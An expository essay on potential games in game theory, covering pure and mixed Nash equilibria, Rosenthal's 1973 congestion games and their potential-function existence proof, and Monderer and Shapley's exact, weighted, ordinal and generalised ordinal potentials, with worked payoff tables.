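# Potential Games and the Existence of Pure Equilibria, from Rosenthal's Congestion Games to Monderer and Shapley

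## Pure equilibria and why a finite game may have none

A potential game is a game in which a single function, shared by all the players, rises when any player gains by changing strategy alone and falls when that player loses. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced the leading examples in 1973, in a model of people choosing among shared resources such as roads, and Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the general theory in 1996. The function matters mainly because, if it has a maximum, the game has a pure equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises. Many other games have no pure equilibrium.

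A finite game consists of a finite set of players, a finite set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player. A strategy profile is a list giving one strategy for each player, and player $i$'s payoff function $u_i$ attaches a number to every profile, higher numbers going with outcomes that $i$ prefers. A player's payoff therefore depends on everybody's choice. With two players the whole game fits in a table, such as this one from a textbook, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*:

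| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 5, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **B** | 3, 7 | −2, 0 |

One player picks the row and the other picks the column. Each cell is a profile, with the row player's payoff first.

Suppose the players are at (B, L), where the row player gets 3 and the column player gets 7. If the row player switches to T while the column player stays at L, the row player gets 5 instead of 3. A switch by one player while all the others keep their strategies is called a unilateral deviation. A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against the others' current strategies. T is the row player's best reply to L, and also to R, where it gives −1 instead of −2. The column player's best reply is R against T and L against B.

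Only at (T, R) is each strategy a best reply to the other. Such a profile is a pure equilibrium, short for pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. Write $s_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone except $i$. Then a profile $s$ is a pure equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every strategy $t_i$ open to that player,

$$u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \ge u_i(t_i, s_{-i}).$$

The inequality is weak, so a profile can be an equilibrium even if a player could switch without gaining or losing. An equilibrium also need not be good for the players. At (T, R) they get −1 and 1, and both would prefer (B, L), but (T, R) is still an equilibrium because neither can do better by switching alone. As Osborne and Rubinstein stress, the concept also does not explain how players arrive at an equilibrium, and it ignores what groups might do by switching together.

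### Matching pennies

Two players each lay down a coin, heads (H) or tails (T). The row player wins if the coins match and the column player wins if they differ. The lecture notes *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium* score a win as 1 and a loss as −1:

| | H | T |
|---|---|---|
| **H** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **T** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

At (H, H), the column player is losing and switches to tails, which raises that player's payoff from −1 to 1. At (H, T), the row player is losing and also switches to tails. At (T, T), the column player switches back to heads, and at (T, H), the row player does too, which returns play to (H, H). Each switch raises the switching player's payoff by 2. The game has only these four profiles, and in each of them one player gains by switching, so it has no pure equilibrium.

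That is reasonable enough for this particular game. Children use it to make random choices, and a stable, predictable way of playing would defeat the purpose. But the cycle does not depend on the tidy payoffs or on one player's win being the other's loss. The first example in Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, has these numbers:

| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 5, −3 | −4, 4 |
| **b** | −5, 5 | 3, −4 |

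Starting from (a, α), the column player gains 7 by moving to β. The row player then gains 7 by moving to b, the column player gains 9 by returning to α, and the row player gains 10 by returning to a. All four gains are strictly positive, so the players would still cycle if all eight payoffs changed slightly. The lack of a pure equilibrium therefore does not depend on the exact payoffs.

### What Nash proved

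Every finite game has an equilibrium if the players can use mixed strategies, as John Nash proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950). A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's original strategies, which are then called pure strategies. The players randomise independently, and the payoff from a profile of mixed strategies is the expected payoff. In Nash's proof, one profile "counters" another if each of its strategies is a best reply to the other profile, so an equilibrium is a profile that counters itself. The profiles that counter a given one form a convex set, because any average of two best replies is also a best reply, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then shows that some profile counters itself.

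The 1951 paper contains a second proof, which is easier to watch at work. For a mixed profile $s$ and a pure strategy $a$ of player $i$, let

$$\varphi_{ia}(s) = \max\bigl(0,\; u_i(a, s_{-i}) - u_i(s)\bigr),$$

which is what $i$ would gain by switching to $a$, or zero if there is nothing to gain. Now replace each player's strategy $s_i$ by

$$s_i' = \frac{s_i + \sum_a \varphi_{ia}(s)\, a}{1 + \sum_a \varphi_{ia}(s)}.$$

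The numerator adds weight to the pure strategies that would do better than the player's current mixed strategy, and the denominator rescales the weights to sum to one. This rule is a continuous map from the set of mixed profiles to itself. That set is closed, bounded and convex, so the map has at least one fixed point by Brouwer's theorem.

Such a profile must be an equilibrium. Among the pure strategies that a player uses with positive probability, at least one does no better than the player's average, so its $\varphi$ is zero and the numerator adds nothing to its probability. If any of the player's other $\varphi$'s were positive, the denominator would exceed one and that probability would shrink. It does not, so every $\varphi$ is zero and no player can gain by switching.

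At the pure profile (H, H) in matching pennies, the row player cannot gain by switching, so the map leaves that player's strategy unchanged. The column player would gain 2 by playing tails, so the map changes that player's strategy from certain heads to heads with probability 1/3 and tails with probability 2/3. The map's only fixed point is the profile in which both players toss fair coins. If the column player chooses heads with probability $q$, the row player expects $2q - 1$ from heads and $1 - 2q$ from tails. These are equal only at $q = 1/2$, and at any other value the row player would stop mixing. The same calculation for the column player shows that the row player must also choose heads with probability 1/2.

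The proof does not work for pure strategies alone. Pure profiles are the corners of the set of mixed profiles, and both fixed-point theorems also require the points between the corners. In matching pennies, the profitable deviations form a cycle through all four corners, so a map that follows them has no fixed point. Every pure equilibrium is still an equilibrium when mixing is allowed, because the payoff of a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs of its pure strategies and so cannot exceed the best of them. But Nash's theorem guarantees only that a finite game has at least one equilibrium, pure or mixed.

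### Why ask for a pure equilibrium

Every finite game has some equilibrium, but pure equilibria deserve separate attention, partly because mixed ones are hard to interpret. Blume, in the lecture notes *Nash Equilibrium*, finds randomising credible in poker and matching pennies but doubts that it describes how a firm decides whether to enter a market. The probabilities can also be peculiar. In the only equilibrium of the three-player poker game that Nash solved as an illustration, the first player opens on a high card with probability $(21 - \sqrt{321})/10$, or about 0.308.

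Some game theorists interpret mixed strategies without assuming that players toss coins. Osborne and Rubinstein read them as shares of a population. In matching pennies, half of the people in each role always play heads, the other half always play tails, and nobody randomises. John Harsanyi proposed instead that each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways only that player observes, so that choices look random to others. I think these interpretations mostly answer the objection about coin tossing.

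They do less about an odd feature of the probabilities themselves, which Blume illustrates with this game:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |

Its only equilibrium is mixed, and the row player chooses A with probability 2/3. If the column player's payoff at (A, A) falls from 0 to −1, the row player chooses A with probability 1/2 instead, even though the row player's own payoffs are the same. The column player's behaviour does not change. A player mixes only when indifferent, so each player's probabilities must keep the other player indifferent.

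The change from 0 to −1 also preserved the column player's ranking of the four outcomes. Pure equilibria depend only on the players' rankings, so no such change can create or remove one. Mixed equilibria also depend on how much more a player likes one outcome than another, so a modeller who uses them has to specify the players' preferences over lotteries.

Mixing can also leave both players worse off. In the game that Osborne and Rubinstein call Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend a concert together but disagree about which. Each gets 2 if they meet at their own favourite, 1 if they meet at the other concert, and 0 if they miss each other. Both ways of meeting are pure equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each goes to their favourite concert with probability 2/3. They then meet with probability only 4/9, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3, which is less than the 1 they would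 get in their less preferred pure equilibrium.

### Games as graphs

The trips round the table in matching pennies can be drawn as a graph, and so can the moves in any finite game. The graph has a point for each profile and an arrow from one profile to another whenever a single player can make that change and strictly gain by it. Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, calls this the improvement graph. The pure equilibria are exactly the points that no arrow leaves.

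An improvement path is a sequence of profiles that follows the arrows: at each step one player deviates and strictly gains. In the first game above, one such path is

(B, R) → (B, L) → (T, L) → (T, R),

with gains of 7 to the column player, 2 to the row player and 1 to the column player. It stops at (T, R) because no arrow leads out of there. In matching pennies the path

(H, H) → (H, T) → (T, T) → (T, H) → (H, H)

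can go on for ever.

In a game with two players and two strategies each, the four profiles form a square in the graph, and each side of the square carries at most one arrow. If there is no pure equilibrium, every corner has an arrow leading out of it. This requires all four arrows, one from each corner, so they must run round the square in a single direction. A two-by-two game therefore lacks a pure equilibrium only if its deviations cycle as they do in matching pennies. If either player is indifferent between their two strategies against some strategy of the other, that side of the square has no arrow and the game has a pure equilibrium.

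In larger games, a cycle in one part of the graph can coexist with an equilibrium in another. Suppose each player in matching pennies has a third option, Out. If both choose Out, each gets 2; if only one does, each gets −2. Then (Out, Out) is a pure equilibrium. But the old cycle remains, and no player in it gains by moving to Out, so players who start at (H, H) and make only profitable deviations never reach the equilibrium.

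Checking the profiles one at a time will find any pure equilibrium of a finite game. Twenty players with two strategies each have 1,048,576 profiles, which a computer can check, but the result holds only for that game. Economists usually want to know that a pure equilibrium exists in every game of a family, such as traffic games with any number of drivers and any pattern of delays on the roads. This requires finding a feature of the payoffs that ensures some point of the graph has no arrow leaving it.

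A finite game has a pure equilibrium if its graph has no cycles. An improvement path that never returns to an earlier profile must stop, because there are only finitely many profiles, and it can stop only at a profile with no arrow leading out, which is a pure equilibrium. The condition is not necessary, since the game with Out has a pure equilibrium even though its graph has a cycle. A potential function rules out cycles by assigning each profile a number that goes up along every arrow, so no path can return to where it began.

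"Up" here assumes that the game is written in payoffs, which players want to be large. Traffic models are usually written in costs, which players want to be small. Since a cost is a payoff with its sign reversed, the potential changes sign too. A deviation that reduces a player's cost therefore lowers the potential, and one looks for an equilibrium where the potential is least rather than greatest. Rosenthal wrote his model in costs, so he proves existence by minimising the potential.

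## Rosenthal's congestion games of 1973 and his existence proof

The idea behind Rosenthal's proof came from the study of road traffic. In 1952 the traffic researcher John Wardrop described how traffic would spread over a road network if every driver chose the quickest route. All the routes in use between two places would take the same time, and any unused route would take longer. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955), in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, found a function whose minimum is an equilibrium of this kind. Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics*, credit the three, who worked at the Cowles Commission, an economics institute then in Chicago, with the first rigorous mathematical version of Wardrop's idea. The RAND Corporation issued their study before Yale University Press published it as a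 book in 1956.

### Traffic as a continuous flow

Their model treats traffic as a continuous flow of very many drivers, none of whom noticeably affects the others. Beckmann and McGuire (1955), in *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, state that each driver takes traffic conditions as given. They set aside large trucking firms and armed forces, whose decisions could affect road conditions, as exceptions for a modified model.

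Let $c_k(x)$ be the time it takes to travel road $k$ when the flow on it is $x$. If the number of trips is fixed, the equilibrium comes from choosing the flows that minimise

$$\sum_k \int_0^{x_k} c_k(t)\,dt.$$

The book's own version has a further term for demand, because it lets people make fewer trips when travel takes longer.

Suppose, for example, that two roads connect the same two towns. The first takes $10 + 20x$ minutes when a fraction $x$ of the drivers use it, and the second always takes 20 minutes. The equilibrium is at $x = 1/2$, where both roads take 20 minutes. The sum of integrals is

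$$\int_0^x (10 + 20t)\,dt + 20(1 - x) = 10x^2 - 10x + 20,$$

which is also smallest at $x = 1/2$. To see why the two agree, move a tiny amount of traffic $\varepsilon$ from the second road to the first. The first integral grows by about $\varepsilon(10 + 20x)$ and the second term shrinks by $20\varepsilon$. The sum therefore falls if the first road is quicker and rises if it is slower, and at the minimum no driver can save time by switching.

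The drivers' total travel time is a different quantity. In this example it is $x(10 + 20x) + 20(1 - x)$, which is smallest at $x = 1/4$. A quarter of the drivers would take 15 minutes and the rest 20, so the average would be 18.75 minutes instead of 20. But drivers on the second road could save five minutes by moving to the first, so this split would not last.

It is hard to say what the sum of integrals measures. *Insights into the Why, How and When of the Traffic Network Equilibrium* (Boyce, 2005) notes that the book introduces the sum to prove that an equilibrium exists, and gives it no interpretation. The book does draw a parallel with mechanics, where a physical system's equilibrium often solves a minimisation or maximisation problem.

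### Whole travellers

A continuous flow may model a city's traffic well, but it can be a poor model of a few travellers, who cannot divide themselves between routes. Rosenthal (1973), in *The Network Equilibrium Problem in Integers*, gives an example with six people who start at the same point and travel to six different destinations. Each person can take a direct road, which costs 40 times the square of its flow, or a route through a junction A. All six routes through A share one road, which costs 7 plus its flow, and the roads beyond A are free.

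In the continuous model, each traveller splits evenly between the two routes. The direct road then costs $40 \times (1/2)^2 = 10$, and the shared road, with a flow of 3, costs $7 + 3 = 10$. If travellers cannot split, going direct costs 40 and going through A costs at most $7 + 6 = 13$, so all six go through A, and the shared road carries twice as much traffic as in the continuous model.

Solutions that divide a traveller between roads are also hard to interpret. In another of Rosenthal's examples, one person can take either of two roads, each with cost $\sqrt{x}$ at flow $x$. The continuous solution sends half of the person down each road, at a cost of about 0.71, but a person who takes one road incurs a cost of 1.

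The alternative is to treat the travellers as players in a game. The operations researchers Abraham Charnes and William Cooper had already noted in 1958 and 1961 that traffic equilibrium was related to Nash equilibrium. With finitely many players, though, Nash's theorem guarantees only an equilibrium that may be mixed, so a commuter might have to choose a route at random each morning.

Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, proved that every game in a broad class that includes the traffic model has a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. The paper is three pages long and cites two works, one by Charnes and Cooper and one by Rosenthal on indivisible travellers.

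### The model

The games in this class are now called congestion games. Each game has $n$ players and a finite set of resources, which Rosenthal called primary factors. Each player must choose one set of resources from a list, and different players may have different lists.

Each resource $k$ has a cost $c_k(x)$ for every possible number of users $x = 1, \dots, n$. For a strategy profile $S = (S_1, \dots, S_n)$, let $x_k(S)$ be the number of players whose chosen set contains resource $k$. Player $i$ then pays

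$$C_i(S) = \sum_{k \in S_i} c_k(x_k(S)),$$

and wants this cost to be as low as possible.

In the first of Rosenthal's two examples, the resources are stretches of road. A player's list contains the routes from their starting point to their destination, and $c_k(x)$ is the time it takes to travel stretch $k$ when $x$ players use it. Two players may share part of their routes even if they start and finish in different places.

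In the second example, firms choose among production processes, and different processes may share set-up costs. If a set-up costs $F$ and $x$ firms split it equally, each pays $F/x$. An additional user therefore lowers the cost for everyone else, whereas on a road an additional user usually raises it. A strategy here can be any set of resources on the player's list and need not form a path.

### The function and the proof

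For each resource, add up the cost for one user, the cost for two users, and so on up to the actual number of users. Then add the results for all the resources:

$$\Phi(S) = \sum_k \bigl[c_k(1) + c_k(2) + \dots + c_k(x_k(S))\bigr].$$

A resource that nobody uses contributes zero. This is the earlier sum of integrals with each integral replaced by a finite sum. Rosenthal points out that if $c_k$ is a step function, equal to $c_k(1)$ up to a flow of one, to $c_k(2)$ from there up to a flow of two, and so on, then its integral up to $x_k$ is exactly the sum in the brackets.

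Now let player $i$ switch from the set $S_i$ to another set $T_i$ on their list while everyone else stays put. Write $x_k$ for the number of users of resource $k$ before the switch. Every resource falls into one of four groups:

| Resource $k$ | Users afterwards | Change in $\Phi$ | Change in player $i$'s cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| in both $S_i$ and $T_i$ | $x_k$ | 0 | 0 |
| in $S_i$ only | $x_k - 1$ | $-c_k(x_k)$ | $-c_k(x_k)$ |
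| in $T_i$ only | $x_k + 1$ | $+c_k(x_k + 1)$ | $+c_k(x_k + 1)$ |
| in neither | $x_k$ | 0 | 0 |

When the player leaves a resource, its sum loses its last term, $c_k(x_k)$, which is exactly what the player was paying there. When the player joins a resource, its sum gains one more term, $c_k(x_k + 1)$. That is exactly what the player now pays there, since the player's own arrival raises the number of users by one. Adding up the rows gives

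$$\Phi(T_i, S_{-i}) - \Phi(S) = \sum_{k \in T_i \setminus S_i} c_k(x_k + 1) - \sum_{k \in S_i \setminus T_i} c_k(x_k) = C_i(T_i, S_{-i}) - C_i(S),$$

where $T_i \setminus S_i$ is the set of resources in $T_i$ but not in $S_i$, and $S_i \setminus T_i$ is the reverse.

The game has finitely many profiles, so $\Phi$ reaches its minimum at one or more of them. If a player could save an amount $d > 0$ by switching alone from such a profile, the switch would also lower $\Phi$ by $d$, which is impossible because $\Phi$ is already at its minimum. No player can save by switching alone, so the profile is a pure equilibrium.

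### Why the function is not total cost

$\Phi$ generally differs from the players' total cost, which is $\sum_k x_k\, c_k(x_k)$ because each of the $x_k$ users of resource $k$ incurs $c_k(x_k)$. $\Phi$ instead counts $c_k(1)$ for the first user, $c_k(2)$ for the second, and so on.

Suppose the players arrive one at a time. Each pays for their resources at prices set by the number of users so far, including themselves, and pays nothing more when others arrive later. The payments add up to $\Phi$. The order of arrival changes who pays which amount but not the sum, because the first user of resource $k$ always pays $c_k(1)$ and the second always pays $c_k(2)$.

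So any player can be treated as the last to arrive. Because everyone else is already in place by then, the last player's payment is that player's actual cost in the game. The earlier payments do not depend on the last player's choice, so if that player changes strategy, $\Phi$ changes by exactly the change in that player's cost. The change in total cost would also include the delay or saving that the player causes for the others, which the player has no reason to consider.

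Two drivers each choose one of two roads. The first road takes 10 minutes for one driver and 20 minutes each for two, and the second always takes 21 minutes. If both drivers use the first road, their total time is 40 minutes and $\Phi = 10 + 20 = 30$. If one of them moves to the second road, that driver's time rises from 20 to 21 minutes and the other's falls from 20 to 10. The total drops to 31 minutes, but $\Phi$ rises by 1, to 31. Neither driver will make this move alone, so both stay on the first road even though separating would reduce their total time.

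### An example with two pure equilibria

A small network from Rosenthal's work on whole travellers has six resources and two players. Player 1 travels from A to B, using either resources 1 and 3 or resources 2 and 4. Player 2 travels from A to C, using either resources 1 and 5 or resources 2 and 6. Resources 1 and 2 each cost the square of the number of users, so 1 for one user and 4 each for two. Resources 3, 4 and 5 are free, and resource 6 costs 1. The table gives player 1's cost, then player 2's cost, then $\Phi$:

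| | {1, 5} | {2, 6} |
|---|---|---|
| **{1, 3}** | 4, 4; $\Phi = 5$ | 1, 2; $\Phi = 3$ |
| **{2, 4}** | 1, 1; $\Phi = 2$ | 4, 5; $\Phi = 6$ |

In the top left cell, both players use resource 1, which contributes $1 + 4 = 5$ to $\Phi$, and their other resources contribute 0. In the bottom right cell, both use resource 2, which also contributes 5, and player 2's use of resource 6 adds 1. In the other two cells, the players use different resources, so resources 1 and 2 contribute 1 each. Resource 6 adds another 1 in the top right cell.

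Each unilateral deviation changes $\Phi$ by the same amount as the deviating player's cost. If player 2 moves from the top left cell to the top right, that player's cost falls from 4 to 2 and $\Phi$ falls from 5 to 3. If player 1 moves from the top left to the bottom left, that player's cost falls from 4 to 1 and $\Phi$ falls from 5 to 2. Total cost does not have this property, since the first move lowers it from 8 to 3 while player 2's cost falls by only 2.

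There are two pure equilibria, with costs (1, 2) and (1, 1), and only the second minimises $\Phi$. At the first, $\Phi$ is 3, and it would rise to 6 if only player 1 switched and to 5 if only player 2 switched. Both players would have to switch at once to reach the minimum of 2. So an equilibrium need not minimise $\Phi$, although every minimum of $\Phi$ is an equilibrium.

This happens even though none of the costs falls as more players join. It could not happen in the continuous model, where costs that never fall with use make the sum of integrals convex, and every equilibrium minimises it. If player 2 were a stream of tiny drivers at the first equilibrium, paying 1 for resource 2 and 1 for resource 6, a few of them could move to resource 1, where the cost would still be about 1, and save nearly 1 each. A whole player who makes the same move raises the number of users of resource 1 to two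 and pays 4.

The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which player 1 chooses {1, 3} with probability 2/3 and player 2 chooses {1, 5} with probability 1/2. If player 1 chooses {1, 3} with probability $p$, player 2's expected cost is $1 + 3p$ for {1, 5} and $5 - 3p$ for {2, 6}, and these are equal at $p = 2/3$. If player 2 chooses {1, 5} with probability $q$, player 1's expected cost is $1 + 3q$ for {1, 3} and $4 - 3q$ for {2, 4}, and these are equal at $q = 1/2$. The equilibrium expected costs are 2.5 for player 1 and 3 for player 2, so both do worse than in either pure equilibrium, mainly because they sometimes use the same resource.

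Randomising also differs from dividing the traffic. In the mixed equilibrium, resource 1 has 7/6 users on average and resource 2 has 5/6, while the continuous solution puts a flow of 1 on each.

### What the proof assumes

Besides the finite numbers of players, resources and strategies, the proof rests on three premises about costs.

The first assumption is that a player's cost is the sum of the costs of the resources they use. This lets the proof compare the change in the player's cost with the change in $\Phi$ one resource at a time. If a traveller cared only about the slowest stretch of the route, replacing another stretch with a quicker one would lower $\Phi$ without changing the traveller's cost.

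The proof also requires every user of a resource to face the same cost. Suppose a resource has a cost of 1 for either of two players alone, but when they share it, the cost is 3 for player 1 and 5 for player 2. If player 1 arrives first, the costs on arrival add up to $1 + 5 = 6$. If player 2 arrives first, they add up to $1 + 3 = 4$. The sum depends on the order of arrival, so $\Phi$ has no single value.

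A player may have any additional cost that depends only on that player's own strategy. For example, if one driver's car burns a fixed amount of extra fuel on a certain road, whatever the traffic, the modeller can add a resource that only this driver uses, with the extra fuel as its cost. The premise rules out only differences in how congestion affects the players.

Finally, each user must count as one unit of load. Suppose a truck takes up as much room as two cars on a road where every vehicle's time in minutes equals the total load in cars. If a car arrives before the truck, their times on arrival sum to $1 + 3 = 4$. If the truck arrives first, they sum to $2 + 3 = 5$. The sum again depends on the order, so the construction fails as it stands. Such a game may still have a pure equilibrium, or it may have none, as in Rosenthal's example of a dispatcher who controls two vehicles.

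These premises apply beyond traffic. Monderer and Shapley later proved that a finite game is isomorphic to a congestion game if it has a function that, whenever one player switches strategy, changes by exactly that player's gain or loss.

In describing the traffic network, Rosenthal assumes that costs are nonnegative and never fall as the number of users grows, but he then remarks that the proof uses neither assumption. The entries in the table of four groups cancel whatever the values of $c_k(1), c_k(2), \dots$ are, and since $\Phi$ takes finitely many values, one of them must be the smallest. Costs can therefore fall with use, or fall and then rise, and they can be negative, which would make them subsidies.

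Falling costs are what the production example needs. Suppose that two firms can share a process with a set-up cost of 12, which they split equally, or that each can use a process of its own at a cost of 8. The shared process costs 12 for one user and 6 each for two:

| | Shared | Own |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared** | 6, 6; $\Phi = 18$ | 12, 8; $\Phi = 20$ |
| **Own** | 8, 12; $\Phi = 20$ | 8, 8; $\Phi = 16$ |

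If both firms share, each pays 6, and either would pay 2 more by leaving. If both use their own processes, each pays 8, and either would pay 4 more by setting up the shared process alone. Both profiles are therefore pure equilibria. $\Phi$ is smallest when both use their own processes, although both firms would prefer to share.

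## Monderer and Shapley's four kinds of potential

Rosenthal's proof relies only on the fact that when a single player switches strategies, $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as that player's cost. The argument therefore works for any finite game that has such a function, whether or not the game involves roads or resources. Dov Monderer of the Technion and Lloyd Shapley of UCLA therefore studied the property itself. They credit Rosenthal as the first to use a potential for games in strategic form, meaning games described by players, strategies and payoffs.

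The first version of Monderer and Shapley's *Potential Games* dates from December 1988, but *Games and Economic Behavior* did not publish the paper until 1996. Other researchers were using the idea well before then. Neyman's *Correlated equilibrium and potential games* (1997) dates its own first version to November 1991 and still lists Monderer and Shapley's paper as forthcoming.

### The definitions

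Take a function $P$ that assigns a number to every profile. When player $i$ moves from $s_i$ to $t_i$ and everyone else stays put, write

$$\Delta u_i = u_i(t_i, s_{-i}) - u_i(s_i, s_{-i}), \qquad \Delta P = P(t_i, s_{-i}) - P(s_i, s_{-i})$$

for the change in that player's payoff and the change in the function. Monderer and Shapley define four kinds of potential by how closely $\Delta P$ must follow $\Delta u_i$. The condition has to hold for every player and every unilateral deviation.

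| Kind of potential | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | $\Delta u_i = \Delta P$ | The function changes by the deviator's gain or loss |
| Weighted | $\Delta u_i = w_i\,\Delta P$, with a fixed $w_i > 0$ for each player | The deviator's gain is a fixed multiple of the change in the function |
| Ordinal | $\Delta u_i > 0$ if and only if $\Delta P > 0$ | The function rises exactly when the deviator gains |
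| Generalised ordinal | if $\Delta u_i > 0$, then $\Delta P > 0$ | The function rises whenever the deviator gains, and may do anything when the deviator is indifferent |

An exact potential is a weighted potential with every weight equal to 1. A weighted potential is ordinal because multiplying by a positive number does not change a sign, and an ordinal potential meets the generalised condition because "if and only if" includes "if". Each class of games therefore contains the one above it in the table. Ewerhart (2017) notes in *Ordinal Potentials in Smooth Games* that each inclusion is strict.

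In an ordinal potential game, $P$ also stays the same when a player switches between strategies that give them equal payoffs. If $P$ rose, the definition would require the player to have gained from the switch, and if it fell, the player would have to gain by switching back.

### An exact potential for the prisoner's dilemma

Monderer and Shapley illustrate the exact kind with a prisoner's dilemma, the game in which each of two players does better by defecting (D) whatever the other does, although both prefer joint cooperation (C) to joint defection. Here are the payoffs and the potential:

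| | D | C |
|---|---|---|
| **D** | 1, 1; $P = 4$ | 9, 0; $P = 3$ |
| **C** | 0, 9; $P = 3$ | 6, 6; $P = 0$ |

There are four possible moves from D to C, and the moves back only reverse the signs:

| Who moves from D to C | The other player's choice | Change in payoff | Change in $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row player | D | 1 to 0, or −1 | 4 to 3, or −1 |
| Row player | C | 9 to 6, or −3 | 3 to 0, or −3 |
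| Column player | D | 1 to 0, or −1 | 4 to 3, or −1 |
| Column player | C | 9 to 6, or −3 | 3 to 0, or −3 |

The potential is highest at joint defection, the game's only pure equilibrium. It is lowest at joint cooperation, where the players' total payoff is highest. Like Rosenthal's $\Phi$, the potential does not track total payoff.

Rosenthal's congestion games fit the same definition, with $-\Phi$ as the exact potential once costs are written as payoffs.

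### Games with a weighted but no exact potential

Double the row player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma:

| | D | C |
|---|---|---|
| **D** | 2, 1 | 18, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 9 | 12, 6 |

The row player's gains and losses are now twice as large, so the old function, with values 4, 3, 3 and 0, is a weighted potential with $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$.

The new game has no exact potential. Along the cycle (D, D) → (C, D) → (C, C) → (D, C) → (D, D), the movers' payoffs change by −2, −3, +6 and +1, which add up to 2. An exact potential would have to change by the same amounts, so its value at (D, D) would be 2 higher at the end of the cycle than at the start, which is impossible. In the original game the changes are −1, −3, +3 and +1, which add up to zero.

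Weighted and exact potential games differ only in the units of the players' payoffs. As *On Coset Weighted Potential Game* (2019) points out, dividing each player's payoffs by that player's weight turns a weighted potential game into an exact one. Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change that player's choices, even among lotteries. It does change comparisons between players, so rescaling generally changes the sum of all players' payoffs.

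The weights here multiply payoffs, whereas the weights in a weighted congestion game are the loads that players put on resources.

### Games with an ordinal but no weighted potential

Go back to the original prisoner's dilemma and replace the row player's payoff of 9 by a number $v$ greater than 6, so that defecting still pays. On the trip round the table, the row player's changes are now $-1$ and $v - 6$, which add up to $v - 7$. The column player's changes still add up to −2. With a weighted potential, each player's changes divided by that player's weight are changes in $P$, so

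$$\frac{v - 7}{w_1} - \frac{2}{w_2} = 0.$$

The game has a weighted potential exactly when $v$ is greater than 7, because only then can positive weights satisfy this equation. When $v$ is 7 or less, each deviation still changes the deviating player's payoff in the same direction as before, so the values 4, 3, 3 and 0 remain an ordinal potential.

In an ordinal potential, only the direction of each change matters, so 100, 2, 2 and 1 would work as well as those numbers.

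Monderer and Shapley's paper opens with an ordinal potential for a market. Each of $n$ firms chooses a positive output $q_i$, the price $F(Q)$ depends on total output $Q$, and every firm has the same constant cost $c$ per unit. Firm $i$'s profit is $q_i(F(Q) - c)$. Now let

$$P(q_1, \dots, q_n) = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n\,(F(Q) - c).$$

$P$ is firm $i$'s profit multiplied by the outputs of all the other firms. While those outputs stay fixed, their product is a positive constant, so $P$ rises exactly when firm $i$'s profit does. This holds for any demand curve. The multiplier changes whenever another firm changes its output, so it cannot serve as a fixed weight. If demand is linear, a different function is an exact potential for the same game.

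When strategies are real numbers and payoffs are smooth, there is less room between ordinal and weighted potentials. Such a game, with an interval of strategies for each player, has a weighted potential if and only if there are positive weights for which

$$w_i \frac{\partial^2 u_i}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_i} = w_j \frac{\partial^2 u_j}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

at every profile and for every pair of players. (The weights in this equation are the reciprocals of those in the table of definitions.) Each derivative measures how a small change in one player's strategy alters what another gains from a small change of their own. In 1996 Monderer and Shapley knew of no useful test of this sort for ordinal potentials. Ewerhart later supplied part of one. If a smooth game has even a generalised ordinal potential, the equation must hold at every equilibrium in the interior of the strategy space,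 provided that the derivatives are not zero there. The weights may differ from one equilibrium to another.

Ewerhart shows why the proviso matters with a two-player game in which player 1's payoff is $-(x_1 + x_2)^2$ and player 2's is $-(x_1 + x_2)^6$. Both players want the sum of their numbers to be as close to zero as possible, so either payoff function is an ordinal potential for the game. At any equilibrium the sum is zero, so the cross derivative of player 1's payoff is −2 and that of player 2's is 0, and no positive weights can make them equal.

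A cycle around a square of profiles leads to the same conclusion without calculus. The players start at $(0, 0)$ and move in turn to $(a, 0)$, $(a, a)$, $(0, a)$ and back to $(0, 0)$. Player 1's payoff changes add up to $2a^2$ and player 2's to $-62a^6$. In the notation of the first table, a weighted potential therefore requires $w_2 = 31a^4 w_1$, so $w_2$ must be 31 times $w_1$ for a square of side 1 and 496 times $w_1$ for a square of side 2. No fixed weights satisfy both conditions, even though the two players rank every pair of profiles the same way.

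### Games with only a generalised ordinal potential

Monderer and Shapley separate the last two classes with this game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **B** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

From (T, L), the row player gains 1 by moving to B, the column player then gains 1 by moving to R, and the row player gains 2 by moving back to T. At (T, R), the column player gets 0, the same as at (T, L).

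An ordinal potential would have to rise at each of the three gains and stay the same when the indifferent column player moves from R to L. That would require

$$P(T, L) < P(B, L) < P(B, R) < P(T, R) = P(T, L),$$

which is impossible. A generalised ordinal potential only has to rise at the three gains. The values 0 at (T, L), 1 at (B, L), 2 at (B, R) and 3 at (T, R) do this, and the fall from 3 to 0 at the last move breaks no rule because nobody gains by that move.

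The game's only pure equilibrium is (T, R), where the column player is indifferent between L and R. If the column player's payoff there were slightly above 0, the column player would prefer R to L against T, and the same four values would be an ordinal potential. If it were slightly below 0, the column player would gain by switching from R to L against T. The players could then cycle through the four outcomes forever, as in matching pennies, and there would be no pure equilibrium.

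Ordinal and generalised ordinal potentials differ only in how they treat ties. If no player is ever indifferent between two of their own strategies, every deviation is a gain or a loss. A generalised ordinal potential rises with every gain and falls with every loss, so it is also an ordinal potential.

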